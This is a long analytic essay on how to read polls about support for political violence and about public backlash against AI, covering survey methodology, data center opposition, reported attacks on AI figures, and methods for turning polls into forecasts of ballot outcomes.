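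Their strongest objection is to the test. The name of a state is a minor detail in a passage of about 100 words, and the paper's own appendix mislabeled some of the states. Kalmoe and Mason add that aggressive people pay less attention and are more likely to endorse violence sincerely. If so, excluding everyone who forgot the state would remove some of the people the survey is meant to count.

The dispute over the attention test concerns a difference of about 5 points on the question about murder. In Study 3, about 26% of the people who failed the test said they supported the killer's actions, compared with 2.9% of those who passed. Support among all respondents would be about 7% if all the supportive answers from people who failed were sincere, and a little over 2% if none were.

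Westwood and colleagues made a similar calculation, first assuming nothing about what disengaged people really thought. If anywhere from none to all of them supported the murder, the true figure could be between 0.9% and 25%. If at most 20% did, it could be no higher than 6.9%. The 20% limit is a judgment, though it is close to the median of the earlier estimates that the paper criticizes.

The rest of the disagreement is about what pollsters should measure. Westwood and colleagues want questions that name a specific act, because policymakers need to know how many people would accept an assault or a murder. For Kalmoe and Mason, the finding is that support depends on wording and context, and they think it is a mistake to search for one exact level. Both sides found that support varies enormously with the details, so their positions are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests. Westwood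 and colleagues also reproduced Kalmoe and Mason's link between aggression and violent views, though it was only about a quarter as large.

PRRI's survey from November and December 2025 supports asking specific questions, and its data are better because almost all respondents came from a probability panel, where careless answers are rarer. Twenty percent agreed that "true American patriots may have to resort to violence" to save the country. Only 7% thought it was justified to damage property as a form of protest, 6% to push or punch a political opponent, and 5% to kill an opponent who "poses a clear danger to the country". PRRI also tested whether the word "patriots" had raised agreement by replacing it with "everyday Americans", but about the same share (21%) agreed.

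A question that names a specific act can still overstate support if it leaves the circumstances open. An online poll titled *Political Violence and Free Speech poll results* asked whether there are times when various measures would be justified "to protect the country from radical extremists". Eleven percent said yes to assassinating political officials, more than double PRRI's figure for killing an opponent. The phrase "are there times" invites respondents to look for an exception, such as assassinating Hitler.

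### What people had in mind

Ryan Kennedy, a political scientist at Ohio State University, tested this in *Support for Violence in the U.S.* (2025). He asked 502 people from CloudResearch's opt-in panel a YouGov question on whether it is "ever justified" for citizens to resort to violence to achieve political goals. The survey ran on September 24, two weeks after Kirk's assassination. An AI interviewer then asked each person up to five open questions about what they thought "resort to violence" meant, which situations they had pictured and why they had answered as they did. Kennedy used a language model to classify the interviews and also read every one himself.

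Seventy-three people, or 14.5%, said violence could sometimes be justified, compared with 11% in YouGov's poll. Many were thinking of the American Revolution, the French Resistance or the railway strikes of the 1890s, and only 15, about 3% of the sample, were thinking of the United States today. Sixty-three of the 73 described violence as a last resort, and three said people could use it before other options had run out.

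Ryan Kennedy found the same kind of gap with a question that doesn't mention violence. In the Chicago Project on Security and Threats' *Understanding Support for Political Violence in America Survey* (2025), which surveyed 2,131 adults in May, 40% of Democrats agreed that force was justified to remove Trump from office. In Kennedy's *Support for Violence in the U.S.* survey, from September 12, 33% of Democrats agreed. But 57% of those who agreed were thinking of legal means, such as impeachment or the 25th Amendment. Only 17 people, about 8% of the Democrats in the sample, seemed to mean illegal violence in response to what Trump had already done. Some of their answers were also ambiguous, and one said that killing Trump could not be justified.

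In the same survey, 29% of Republicans agreed that using the military to stop protests against Trump's agenda was justified. Almost all of them were picturing riots. Only four of the Republicans, fewer than 3%, indicated that they might support using soldiers against peaceful protesters.

These interviews show that people who give the same answer can mean very different things, but they are weaker evidence about exact percentages. The 3% comes from 15 people, so its margin of error is about 1.5 points even if we treat the sample as random. Kennedy calls the results preliminary.

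The interview may also have changed what people said. Someone who clicked "yes" in anger may prefer to cite the French Resistance when an interviewer asks for an example. Kennedy accepts that people may be less candid when asked directly. *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), a summary by his own institute, IDEA, reports that views became more polarized after clarification, which suggests that the AI interview shaped opinion.

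Robert Pape, who directs the Chicago Project, reads the evidence differently. According to *When Political Violence Becomes Acceptable* (Joondeph, 2026), a partisan opinion column that reports his work secondhand, Pape found that 25% of adults supported using force to prevent Trump from being president, and that 55% of those took "force" to include assassination. Together the two figures would mean that about 14% of adults endorsed a statement they understood to cover killing the president. But a person can recognize that "force" includes assassination and agree with the statement while supporting only milder kinds of force. To find out how many support assassination, a pollster would need to ask the same people which kinds of force they themselves would accept.

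Support could also rise above Kennedy's 3%. Besides the 15 people who were thinking of the United States now, 16 others were thinking at least partly of a possible American future. People who raised the future mentioned things like a military takeover or an authoritarian government. Those 16 do not support violence today, but they might if they came to believe such a future had arrived.

### Has support risen?

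Long-run polling provides little evidence that support for political violence has grown, though much of the alarm about these polls is about growth. In both 1970 and 1995, about 15% of Americans told Gallup that violence was sometimes justified, almost the same share as in 2025. Maese and Ritter warn that the wording and methods changed between surveys. They also note that adults under 30 and men under 45 have become more likely to accept political violence, even though the overall share has been stable.

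Overall agreement with PRRI's statement about patriots and violence has also been steady, while agreement within each party has changed. The total has stayed near 20% since March 2021, apart from a peak of 23% in 2023. Among Republicans, agreement fell from 35% in August 2021, when Joe Biden was president, to 19% in late 2025. Among Democrats, it rose from 12% to 17% between September and December 2025. People seem to be more open to violence when the other party is in power, though the parties differed by only two points in the last survey.

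Wintemute, Crawford and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in views of democracy and society and support for political violence*, report that support in the UC Davis survey fell between 2022 and 2023. From mid-2024 to mid-2025, the share justifying violence for at least one of 20 objectives rose from 32.3% to 35.6%, and support for 16 of the 20 rose slightly. Among people who justified violence for at least one objective, willingness to damage property or to threaten or injure someone did not change, and willingness to kill fell slightly. But their willingness to commit violence alone or in a group, and to organize group violence, rose slightly. They conclude that support for political violence and willingness to commit it increased only modestly. The survey ended in June 2025, so it doesn't cover the period after Kirk's death.

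The Polarization Research Lab has surveyed 1,000 Americans a week since September 2022, according to More in Common's *Attitudes towards political violence in the United States*. Support for partisan murder fell from about 3% in the weeks before Charlie Kirk's assassination to 1% in the weeks after, among both Democrats and Republicans. With samples of that size, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

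The fall also limits how much of the earlier support careless respondents can explain. People who click at random have no reason to answer differently after an assassination. If they were as common in the lab's surveys before September 10 as after it, they contributed at most the 1 point that remained. The other 2 points must then have come from people who read the question and said they approved of partisan murder. The polls can't show whether those people changed their minds, stopped treating the question as a joke, or became unwilling to admit their view.

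Later results are mixed. A PolitiFact review in May 2026 found growing tolerance of violence among Democrats and liberals, although most people of every political affiliation rejected it. *Support for political violence drops across the board* (Dolan, 2026) reports a survey in which willingness to commit physical harm fell across the political spectrum before the midterm elections.

Support for political violence and the number of attacks can change independently. *The Return of Political Violence* (Kalmoe 2026) describes political violence as rare but rising, and calls the trend worrisome. A few dozen more attackers would be a large increase in violence but too few people to change a poll's results.

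### The share that remains

After the corrections, estimates of support for killing someone over politics fall mostly between 1% and 5%. The Polarization Research Lab found 1% to 3%, and experiments by Westwood and colleagues found about 3%. PRRI found 5% support for killing an opponent who endangers the country. In the UC Davis survey, 1.8% said they were very or completely willing to kill. Support for milder acts is a little higher. In Verasight's *Views on political violence* (2026), about 7% said it was acceptable to assault someone for a cause they agreed with.

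These sources are not fully independent, because Westwood leads the Polarization Research Lab and led the 2022 experiments. But PRRI and UC Davis used different questions and probability panels, and their results are of the same order of magnitude.

Westwood and colleagues' range of 0.9% to 6.9% is about 2.5 million to 18 million adults. Even the low end may include some mistakes, because people who remember the name of a state can still click the wrong answer. Reports of supporting violence held up better under questioning than reports of drinking bleach did, since some of the people Kennedy interviewed still defended violence in the United States today. The true figure is very unlikely to be zero, but it could be somewhat below 1%.

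Pape told PolitiFact that "tens of millions of Americans support political violence" and that 75% to 80% abhor it. That is a fair summary of the answers to vague questions, since the 20% who agreed with PRRI's statement about patriots represent more than 50 million adults. But it would greatly overestimate how many people approve of murder.

Many Americans overestimate their political opponents' support for violence. In Westwood's data, people guessed that nearly a third of their opponents support partisan murder, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Under 2% supported it in his surveys over three years.

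Even among people who say they would kill, most will not do it. The 1.8% in the UC Davis survey represents more than 4.5 million adults. If one in a thousand of them attacked someone in a year, there would be more than 4,500 attacks, nearly a hundred times the 48 incidents that Westwood and colleagues counted for 2019.

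## How many people would act against AI?

There is a similar gap between what people say they would do and what they do for acts much milder than killing, such as signing a petition. To judge a poll about action against AI, we need to compare its results with what people have done.

### Pausing or slowing AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. YouGov asked Americans about the idea using three wordings, and found that 58% to 61% supported a pause and 19% to 23% opposed it. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group, then asked 2,444 people a question intended to be more neutral. In one wording, YouGov had said that more than 1,000 technology leaders signed the letter. Rethink Priorities said only that some had, and added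 that other technology leaders disagreed. It found 51% in support and 25% opposed. The counterargument may not explain the whole drop in support, because YouGov also mentioned opposition to the pause in one version and still found 60% support.

Two polls in September 2026 asked about similar choices. Politico's offered only pausing or continuing, and 48% chose the pause. Quinnipiac's also offered slowing down, and only 30% wanted companies to stop. If the two samples were alike, more than a third of the people who back a pause would choose a slowdown instead when a poll offers one. This fits a CBS News finding from the same month that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it.

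Worry about AI has grown since 2023, but support for a pause does not seem to have grown. Among people who took a side, 74% backed a pause in the YouGov version that mentioned opposition, 67% in Rethink Priorities' poll and 61% in Politico's. These figures don't show that support fell, because the 2023 questions were about pausing some kinds of research, while Politico's was about pausing AI development in general, which is a bigger step.

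Other polls report higher support for restricting AI because their questions make the restriction hard to oppose. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, just under two-thirds backed an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. Opposing that pause meant accepting advanced AI that had not been proven safe. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, about eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid development, but few people want any technology developed carelessly.

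Specific rules for AI also poll well. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), 65% supported mandatory government review of the most capable models, against 22% for voluntary review. Only 16% of voters would bar states from regulating AI. The institute campaigns for such rules, but both questions at least gave respondents a real alternative.

These questions rarely mention the downsides of a restriction. President Trump, for example, opposes a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten adults call it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half say the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer say it of competing with China. Since 64% in that poll think AI is moving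 too fast, at least about 14% must hold that view and also rate innovation as highly important. A pollster would have to make these people choose between slower AI development and innovation to find out which they would give up.

Very few people have done anything to bring about a pause. The 2023 letter, which anyone could sign, collected more than 30,000 signatures worldwide. In Rethink Priorities' poll, 51% supported the letter's proposal, which corresponds to about 130 million American adults. Most of them had probably never seen the letter or been asked to sign it.

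### Giving up AI

A person who dislikes AI can also stop using it, which requires no organization. In the Fox News poll, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years, but 48% used it at least monthly, up 6 points in six months. In Gallup's survey of Gen Z, anger about AI rose nine points while use held steady.

There is no sign of a general boycott, though usage totals could hide a small one if new users outnumber the people who quit. Use is also a poor measure of approval, because many people don't freely choose to use AI. In a survey of 1,200 senior executives by Writer (2026), a company that sells AI agents to businesses, 60% said they plan to lay off employees who can't or won't adopt AI.

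### Petitions and protests

In May 2026, Verasight asked 1,000 adults which actions they would consider if someone proposed a new data center in their community, with multiple answers allowed. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) reports that 40.1% chose signing a petition against it and 20.4% attending a protest. Two weeks earlier, YouGov had asked 1,140 adult citizens what they had ever done as a form of protest, for any cause.

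| Act | Would consider it against a local data center | Have ever done it, for any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a petition | 40.1% | 37% |
| Contact an official | 27.9% | 23% had written a letter, 19% had called |
| Speak at a local meeting | 25.5% | 14% had taken part in a meeting or town hall |
| Attend a protest | 20.4% | 23% |
| None | 37.5% | 46% had done none of 26 listed acts |

Sources: Verasight for the second column, YouGov for the third.

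The petition figures are close, and signing takes little effort. The meeting figures are much harder to believe. If the two samples are comparable, at least 11 of the 25.5 percentage points must come from people who have never taken part in a community meeting on any subject. Speaking in front of neighbors and a planning board is also harder than sitting in the audience.

Protests show a similar gap if we count only the past year. Just 10% of YouGov's respondents had attended any protest in that period, even though it included some very large demonstrations against the Trump administration. Twice that share told Verasight they would consider protesting against a single building.

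More people could act than past behavior suggests, though, because a data center next door could bring out people who have never protested before. Most opponents have not yet had that reason to protest. In the May poll by Milltown Partners, according to Axios, only 8% of those who opposed data centers knew of one near their home.

Verasight also overstated the result by asking what people would "consider doing" and then reporting in its summary that they "would" do it. The figures don't quite establish the summary's heading, "Most would push back", either. If nobody skipped the question, 62.5% ticked at least one action, but up to 18.4% may have ticked only the two actions in support of the data center. The share who would consider opposing it is therefore between 44% and 62.5%.

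The ratio of opponents to supporters who would act is probably more reliable than the number on either side. About three people say they would contact an official to oppose the project for each one who would do so to support it, and the ratio is the same for speaking at a meeting. If both sides exaggerate by the same factor, the ratio is still right. It is also close to Gallup's 71% against and 27% in favor.

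The crowd at a protest against AI would probably not be representative of the people who oppose it in polls. In YouGov's survey, 22% of Democrats had protested in the past year, compared with 4% of Republicans. Among college graduates, 16% had protested, compared with 7% of everyone else. Opposition to data centers is much more evenly spread across these groups, so a reporter who judged it by the crowd at a march would overestimate how Democratic and educated the opponents are.

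### How many intentions turn into action?

In a 2002 review of studies of behaviors such as exercise and cancer screening, the psychologist Paschal Sheeran found that people who intended to do something did it about half the time. A person can do most of these things alone, but protesting also requires that someone organize an event and that the person hear about it and be free that day.

Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema studied how sympathy turned into participation in a Dutch town before a 1983 demonstration against nuclear missiles in The Hague, one of the largest in the country's history. About three-quarters of the residents they interviewed sympathized with the cause, about one in ten intended to go, and about 4% went. Most sympathizers who didn't go had never intended to, either because they had not heard of the demonstration or because they did not want to attend. A poll that measures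 only sympathy therefore provides very little information about turnout.

The gap between what people said they would do and what they did was even larger for the online petition in Battiston and colleagues' survey. About one person signed it for every 14 who had said they would.

Suppose a company proposes a data center in a county of 100,000 adults. Verasight's figures imply that 40,100 of them would consider signing a petition against it. The petition would get about 20,000 signatures if half of them signed, but about 2,800 if they signed at the rate that Battiston and colleagues observed. The lower figure is probably the better guess, since considering is weaker than intending, though a local project may motivate people more than a general petition about AI. A protest with the 4% turnout of the historic national protest in the Netherlands would draw 4,000 people, a fifth of the 20,400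 who would consider going, but few local protests could match that turnout.

### "Sabotage" at work

In a survey by the company Writer, 29% of employees, and 44% of those in Gen Z, admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. The research firm Workplace Intelligence helped conduct the survey between December 17, 2025 and January 25, 2026, in the United States and five European countries or regions. The 29% figure is based on responses from 1,200 employees.

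Writer's examples of "sabotage" are entering company information into public AI tools, using unapproved tools, and refusing to use AI, whereas the word suggests breaking machines. Angelo (2026), in *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job*, adds that some workers tampered with performance reviews or deliberately did poor work to make AI look less effective.

Only some of these acts are resistance. An employee who pastes a confidential report into ChatGPT to get a summary, or who uses an unapproved chatbot because they prefer it to the one the company bought, is breaking a rule because they want to use AI. Both acts may be security problems, but counting them as backlash treats willing AI users as opponents.

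Writer's own figures are hard to reconcile. Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) says that 35% of employees have entered proprietary information into public AI tools. Only 29% count as saboteurs, even though this act is one of the examples of sabotage, so at least 6% of employees must have done it without admitting to sabotage. They may have taken the question to be about their purpose, in which case the 29% would contain more real resistance than the examples suggest. Or they may not have thought of what they did as sabotage.

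The previous year's survey gives a better idea of how common deliberate resistance is. It covered 800 employees and 800 executives, according to Virtualization Review's *Enterprise AI Survey Shows Divisions, Tension & Sabotage* (2025). Workplace Insight's *A third of employees are quietly sabotaging workplace AI* reports that 31% of employees had done something that could count as sabotage, including failing to report a security breach. Only around one in ten had lowered the quality of their work on purpose, tampered with performance metrics or refused to use AI. A retail data analyst told the site that outright sabotage was rare, and that colleagues more often ignored AI features or went back to working by hand.

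The overall share fell from 31% to 29% between the two surveys, a difference that chance could easily explain. Even if careless answers did not inflate the results, only about one employee in ten appears to resist AI at work, and there is no sign of an increase.

That share applies only to employees who already use generative AI at work, because Writer's 2026 survey required it. The survey therefore left out the most determined resisters, who refuse to use AI at all. It also counted eager rule-breakers as resisters.

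According to Angelo's headline, young workers sabotage AI because they fear for their jobs. Among the employees who admitted to sabotage, 30% gave that reason, or about 9% of all employees surveyed. Another 28% cited AI's security risks, which is a sensible reason to refuse to use AI but an odd one for putting company secrets into a public chatbot.

Writer has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells AI tools that let a company's IT department control what employees do with them, and unapproved use gives companies a reason to buy them. In the same release, 76% of executives call employee sabotage a serious threat to their company's future.

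### Attacks on people

Early on April 6, 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councilman who had supported a data center project. Neither he nor his son was hurt. A note at the door read "No Data Centers". Police called the shooting isolated and targeted, and had not identified a suspect when CBS News reported the story.

Four days later, a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas about an hour later outside the company's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in with a chair, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent*. According to CTC Sentinel's (2026) description of the federal complaint, he told security staff that he meant to burn the building and kill anyone inside. He reportedly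 had a jug of kerosene and a list of names and home addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. In his online writings, he warned that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction.

The man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's CEO faced a state charge of attempted murder as well as federal charges. At a hearing in July, the judge set a date for the preliminary hearing and new details emerged about his mental health, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). He had belonged to a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. That group and many others critical of AI distanced themselves from the attack, according to *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026), a briefing from The Soufan Center, a security research organization.

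Two days after the Molotov cocktail attack, police arrested two people aged 23 and 25 after someone fired a gun near Altman's home. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether they were targeting him, so the shooting should not count as an attack over AI without further evidence.

The same caution applies to a June plot to attack a UFC fight at the White House. The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) says the plotters' grievances included the water that data centers use. Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, describes a weaker link. One affidavit alleges that a suspect had been in contact with a group concerned about data centers and water, among other things. That contact doesn't show that the suspect shared the concern or acted on it.

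No pollster appears to have asked Americans whether violence against AI leaders or data centers is justified. General surveys of political violence can't substitute for that question, because they cover violence against partisan opponents or for aims such as stopping police violence. Someone might approve of violence for one of those causes but oppose an attack on a data center, or the reverse.

The nearest poll came less than two weeks after the attack on Altman's home. Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) found that 28% of 2,000 adults had an unfavorable opinion of him and 18% a favorable one. Another 24% had neither, and 31% did not know who he was. The poll measured opinions of Altman, not support for harming him. In any future poll on the subject, about three in ten respondents would be judging an attack on someone they don't know of.

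Online posts offer some evidence of approval of violence, but they can't show what percentage of people approve. The Soufan Center monitored posts about data centers, mainly on X and Reddit, from July 2025 to July 2026. It found hundreds of posts and comments with threatening language, a small fraction of the total, and judged that many were not credible. Most direct threats of violence were against buildings. After the attack on Altman's home, the center found a limited but notable number of messages supporting the attacker, far fewer than after the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in December 2024.

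These counts depend on the search terms. People who want to avoid moderators misspell words such as "arson" or post pictures of fire instead, so the center probably missed some threats. One person can also write dozens of posts, and people who post about data centers are not a representative sample of the country.

Threats matter even when nobody carries them out. In May, the treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, where a company was building a contested data center, resigned, citing death threats. In the CTC Sentinel article, the political violence scholar Yannick Veilleux-Lepage suggests that attackers will turn to local officials as executives improve their security. The shooting at Gibson's home came before the attack on Altman's, so it doesn't test this prediction well, but it shows that local officials are already at risk.

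### What opponents have stopped

Peaceful opponents have had far more effect than violent ones. Residents of Monterey Park, California, voted to ban data centers from the city permanently, the Soufan Center reports, and New York adopted the first statewide moratorium on the largest data centers. Fourteen states were considering moratoriums in June, according to Abrams. The Monterey Park vote is stronger evidence that people will act than any poll, because residents had to turn out and their decision was binding, but it covers only one city.

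The fullest record of organized opposition to data centers comes from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs. The project counted 142 groups in 24 states in its first report. By the end of 2025 it had found hundreds in 42 states, and activity had risen sharply in the second half of the year.

Far fewer people probably belong to these groups than oppose data centers in polls. If there were 500 groups with 200 active members each, that would be 100,000 people, or about 0.04% of American adults. A national poll of 1,000 people would probably include none of them. Such groups can still win, because a few hundred people can fill a council chamber and most residents who would have supported the project stay at home.

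Data Center Watch estimates that local opposition blocked $18 billion worth of projects and delayed another $46 billion worth between May 2024 and March 2025. In the next three months, it estimates, opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion worth, compared with $64 billion in the whole earlier period. The National Security Institute also says that public opposition has stopped billions of dollars' worth of projects and stalled many more.

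The dollar totals exaggerate the amount of construction that opponents have prevented. More than two-thirds of the first total came from projects that were only delayed, and a developer that loses in one county can apply in another. A few enormous projects can also account for most of a quarter's total, so the jump from $64 billion to $98 billion doesn't show how much the number of successful campaigns grew. Developers sometimes abandon projects for other reasons, such as a lack of electricity or money, and opponents may get the credit.

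## How should forecasters use these polls?

A forecaster has to turn a percentage of people into the probability of an event. For example, a Bowling Green State University poll in October 2026 found that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction, as Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. The chance that Ohio will have a statewide moratorium by the end of 2027 is far below 71%. The steps for estimating that chance also work for most other questions about laws and votes, but violent attacks are too rare and need a different approach.

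### Follow one question over time

Polls on local data centers differed by as much as 41 points on the level of opposition but largely agreed on how fast it grew.

| Series | Place named in the question | First poll | Latest poll | Rise per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research | Local area | 26% (March 2025) | 65% (April 2026) | 3.0 points |
| Annenberg | Respondent's area | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) | 3.0 points |
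| Politico/Public First | Within three miles of home | 28% (January 2026) | 50% (October 2026) | 2.4 points |

If a pollster's wording or panel adds ten points to opposition in both January and October, subtracting one result from the other removes the ten points. So a forecaster should trust a change in answers to the same question more than the level of opposition in any single poll.

The change still has to be larger than sampling error. Annenberg's summer survey of 1,320 people had a margin of error of 3.5 points, about the same as its spring survey. The margin on the difference between them is √(3.5² + 3.5²), or 4.9 points, so the 12-point rise in opposition could be anywhere from 7 to 17 points. If opinion had stayed the same, a gap that large would appear by chance about once in 500,000 tries. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country fell from 42% to 39%, which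 is within the margin.

The true rise was probably a little under 12 points. The measured rise was the largest change on any AI question in the two surveys, and the largest of many measured changes is usually partly due to chance.

Opposition also rose by more than the margin of error in Change Research's polls. It increased 13 points between December 2025, when the firm polled 1,520 voters (margin of error 2.7 points), and April 2026, when it polled 2,702 (2.0 points). The margin on the difference is 3.4 points. Change Research did alter the question in April, when it tested whether mentioning AI mattered, but local opposition was nearly the same in both versions.

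Extending these trends is risky. Opposition in Change Research's polls would pass 100% within a year of April 2026 if it kept rising three points a month. In early 2025 most voters had heard little or nothing about data centers in their communities, and opinions about an unfamiliar subject can move quickly. By the summer of 2026, only 25% of Annenberg's respondents neither supported nor opposed a local data center, and 14% supported one, so fewer people were left who could become opponents. A sensible forecast for the end of 2027 would put opposition a few points above its autumn 2026 level and allow for a possible fall.

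### Pool the pollsters

Averaging several polls reduces random error, but it can create a false trend when different firms publish in different months. Gallup found 71% opposed in March and Politico found 41% in July. A chart combining those two results would show opposition falling sharply, although it was rising in every series above.

The remedy is to estimate each firm's house effect and subtract it. Here is an invented example with three pollsters, one of which does not poll in the autumn:

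| Pollster | Spring | House effect | Autumn | Autumn, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | +11 | 73% | 62% |
| B | 46% | −13 | No poll | |
| C | 61% | +2 | 65% | 63% |
| Average | 59% | | 69% | 62.5% |

Each house effect is the firm's spring result minus the spring average. The raw averages rise by 10 points, mostly because pollster B is absent. After adjusting for house effects, the rise is 3.5 points.

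With only one spring poll per firm, each estimated house effect includes some sampling error, so it is better to estimate it from several polls. The adjustment also can't show which firm is right. If pollster A's method is accurate, every adjusted figure is 11 points too low. Election pollsters can check their estimates against the result, but most questions about AI never come to a vote.

Ohio forecasts should pool only the polls that asked about a moratorium, since opposing a nearby data center is a different opinion. Milltown Partners' national poll found 49% in favor of a moratorium and 16% against, or about 75% support among those who took a side. Milltown had found less opposition to a data center near home than any other pollster, so its method probably did not exaggerate support for a moratorium. Its 75% is close enough to Bowling Green's 71% to use 71% as the starting point.

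### Widen the margin

The margin of error covers only sampling error, and election polls show how large the other errors can be. In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 state-level races between 1998 and 2014 with the results. The typical error was 3.5 points on a candidate's share of the vote, about twice what the usual margins imply. The 95% intervals contained the result for only 73% of Senate polls, 74% of governors' polls and 88% of presidential polls.

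Part of the error is common to all the polls in a race, probably because pollsters have trouble reaching the same groups and use similar rules to guess who will vote. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues estimate this shared error at about 2 points on average, and averaging polls cannot remove it. If each poll also has an error of its own of 3 points, averaging four polls cuts that part to 1.5 points, and the total error is √(1.5² + 2²), or 2.5 points. Averaging a hundred polls still leaves a total of about 2 points.

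Polls in the final three weeks of the 2026 midterm campaign had Democrats about 9 points ahead in the national House vote, but they were on track to win it by about 14, according to Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, checked five pollsters' final surveys in six close Senate races. Their average errors ranged from 2.1 points for The New York Times and Siena to 7.15 for Emerson.

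Those errors measure the gap between two candidates, which makes them look worse than the historical average for a single candidate's share. If a candidate's share is 2 points too low and the opponent's is 2 points too high, the gap is off by 4. Halving the 2026 figures gives errors of about 1 to 3.6 points on a candidate's share, in line with the 3.7-point typical miss that Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found for Senate polls. Rothschild (2026), in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, calls the result a major polling miss, but a forecaster who had doubled the stated margins would have expected errors of this size.

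The direction of the error is harder to predict. Every miss of more than 5 points in Stevenson's comparison understated the Democrats. But *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling* (2022) found that polls overstated them by about 2 points in the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. Forecasters should therefore widen the interval on both sides rather than correct the next set of polls for the last set's error.

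Morris blames most of the 2026 miss on the models that pollsters use to decide who is likely to vote. A poll of all Ohioans doesn't use such a model, but a forecast of an Ohio ballot measure needs one, because voters may differ from the people who answered the poll.

As a rule of thumb, forecasters can double a poll's stated margin of error when estimating the level of support. With a stated margin of 4 points, this would put Ohio's support for a temporary ban between 63% and 79%. The margin on a change between polls in the same series needs less widening, because much of the extra error cancels out.

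### From a popular idea to a vote

Even a poll that measures opinion perfectly can forecast a vote poorly. The political scientists Christopher Warshaw and John Sides and the data scientist Jonathan Robinson matched about 200 statewide ballot initiatives with estimates of opinion on the same subject in the same state. Robinson told Grossmann (2022, *When Public Opinion Goes to the Ballot Box*) that the correlation between polls and votes was between 0.6 and 0.7, which means polls accounted for a third to a half of the variation in results.

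Polls and votes differed most on the most popular proposals. In Nevada, an estimated 86% supported background checks for all gun sales, but a 2016 measure to require them got 50.4% of the vote. Conservative proposals that were popular in polls, such as requiring parental consent for a minor's abortion, also did worse at the ballot box. Polls came closest to the results on issues where opinion was evenly divided.

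One explanation for the gap between issue polls and ballot results is status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. Poll respondents say whether they like an idea, while voters on a ballot measure decide whether to change the law. In *Why Do Ballot Measure Outcomes Differ From Issue Polling Estimates?*, Robinson, Warshaw and Sides (2023) tested this explanation on about 3,000 people in 2020 and 6,000 in 2022 by telling some of them that a policy would replace current law. They conclude that status quo bias probably explains some of the gap, although the reminder did not always move answers in the expected direction.

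Morris (2021) offers another possible explanation in *Yes, you can generally trust issue polling*. Polls interview all adults, but only some of them vote. Voters tend to be a little more conservative than adults in general. That could explain why liberal measures do worse than polls suggest, but it can't explain the losses of conservative ones.

Campaigns also change minds. In 2020, Illinois voted on an amendment to allow higher tax rates on higher incomes. City Journal's *Ballot Initiatives Go Bust* reports that support fell from two-thirds of voters in spring polls to 55% in one autumn survey, and that the amendment got 45% of the vote. Opponents had argued that the change would lead to higher taxes for everyone.

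Some popular proposals keep their support when they go to a vote. The Fulcrum cites a Maine measure against foreign spending on elections, which got 86% of the vote after a 2022 survey found 79% support nationwide. Hardly anyone has a reason to campaign for foreign spending, which may be why support held up.

### How data centers fared on the ballot

Voters have so far been at least as hostile to data centers as poll respondents. In April 2026, Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted roughly two to one for a measure restricting future projects (Katzenberger 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*). The permanent ban in Monterey Park, California, passed with 88% of the vote, 10,321 to 1,362 (Fox Business, *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*). On November 3, 41 local measures in ten states concerned data centers, and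 the side opposing development won 40. Voters passed 27 that restricted data centers or expressed opposition and rejected 13 that favored them (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

The record is less conclusive than it looks because these communities were not typical. Measures usually reach the ballot where a project is already causing a dispute or people have organized, and 21 of the 41 were in Ohio.

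Status quo bias may also have helped the opponents. To someone living near a proposed site, the data center is the change, and a ban keeps the town as it is. In the 13 contests over measures that favored data centers, opponents only needed people to vote no. The one exception fits this reading, because voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected an extra review requirement for industrial projects in general, which would have changed the rules.

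A statewide moratorium would be a harder test, because technology companies, construction firms and utilities would have good reason to spend heavily against it, and some regions want the investment. *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026) notes that places with falling property tax revenue have welcomed data centers despite local opposition.

Subtracting 13 points from 71% is a reasonable guess, which gives an expected vote of 58%. The Nevada measure lost 36 points, the Illinois amendment lost about 22 from its spring level, and the Maine measure gained 7. The first two are well known because the polls were so wrong, so their losses are larger than usual. The local data center votes suggest little or no loss. Because these cases differ so much, we assume a standard deviation of 10 points around 58%, which means an Ohio measure would pass about four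 times in five.

### Did AI decide the midterms?

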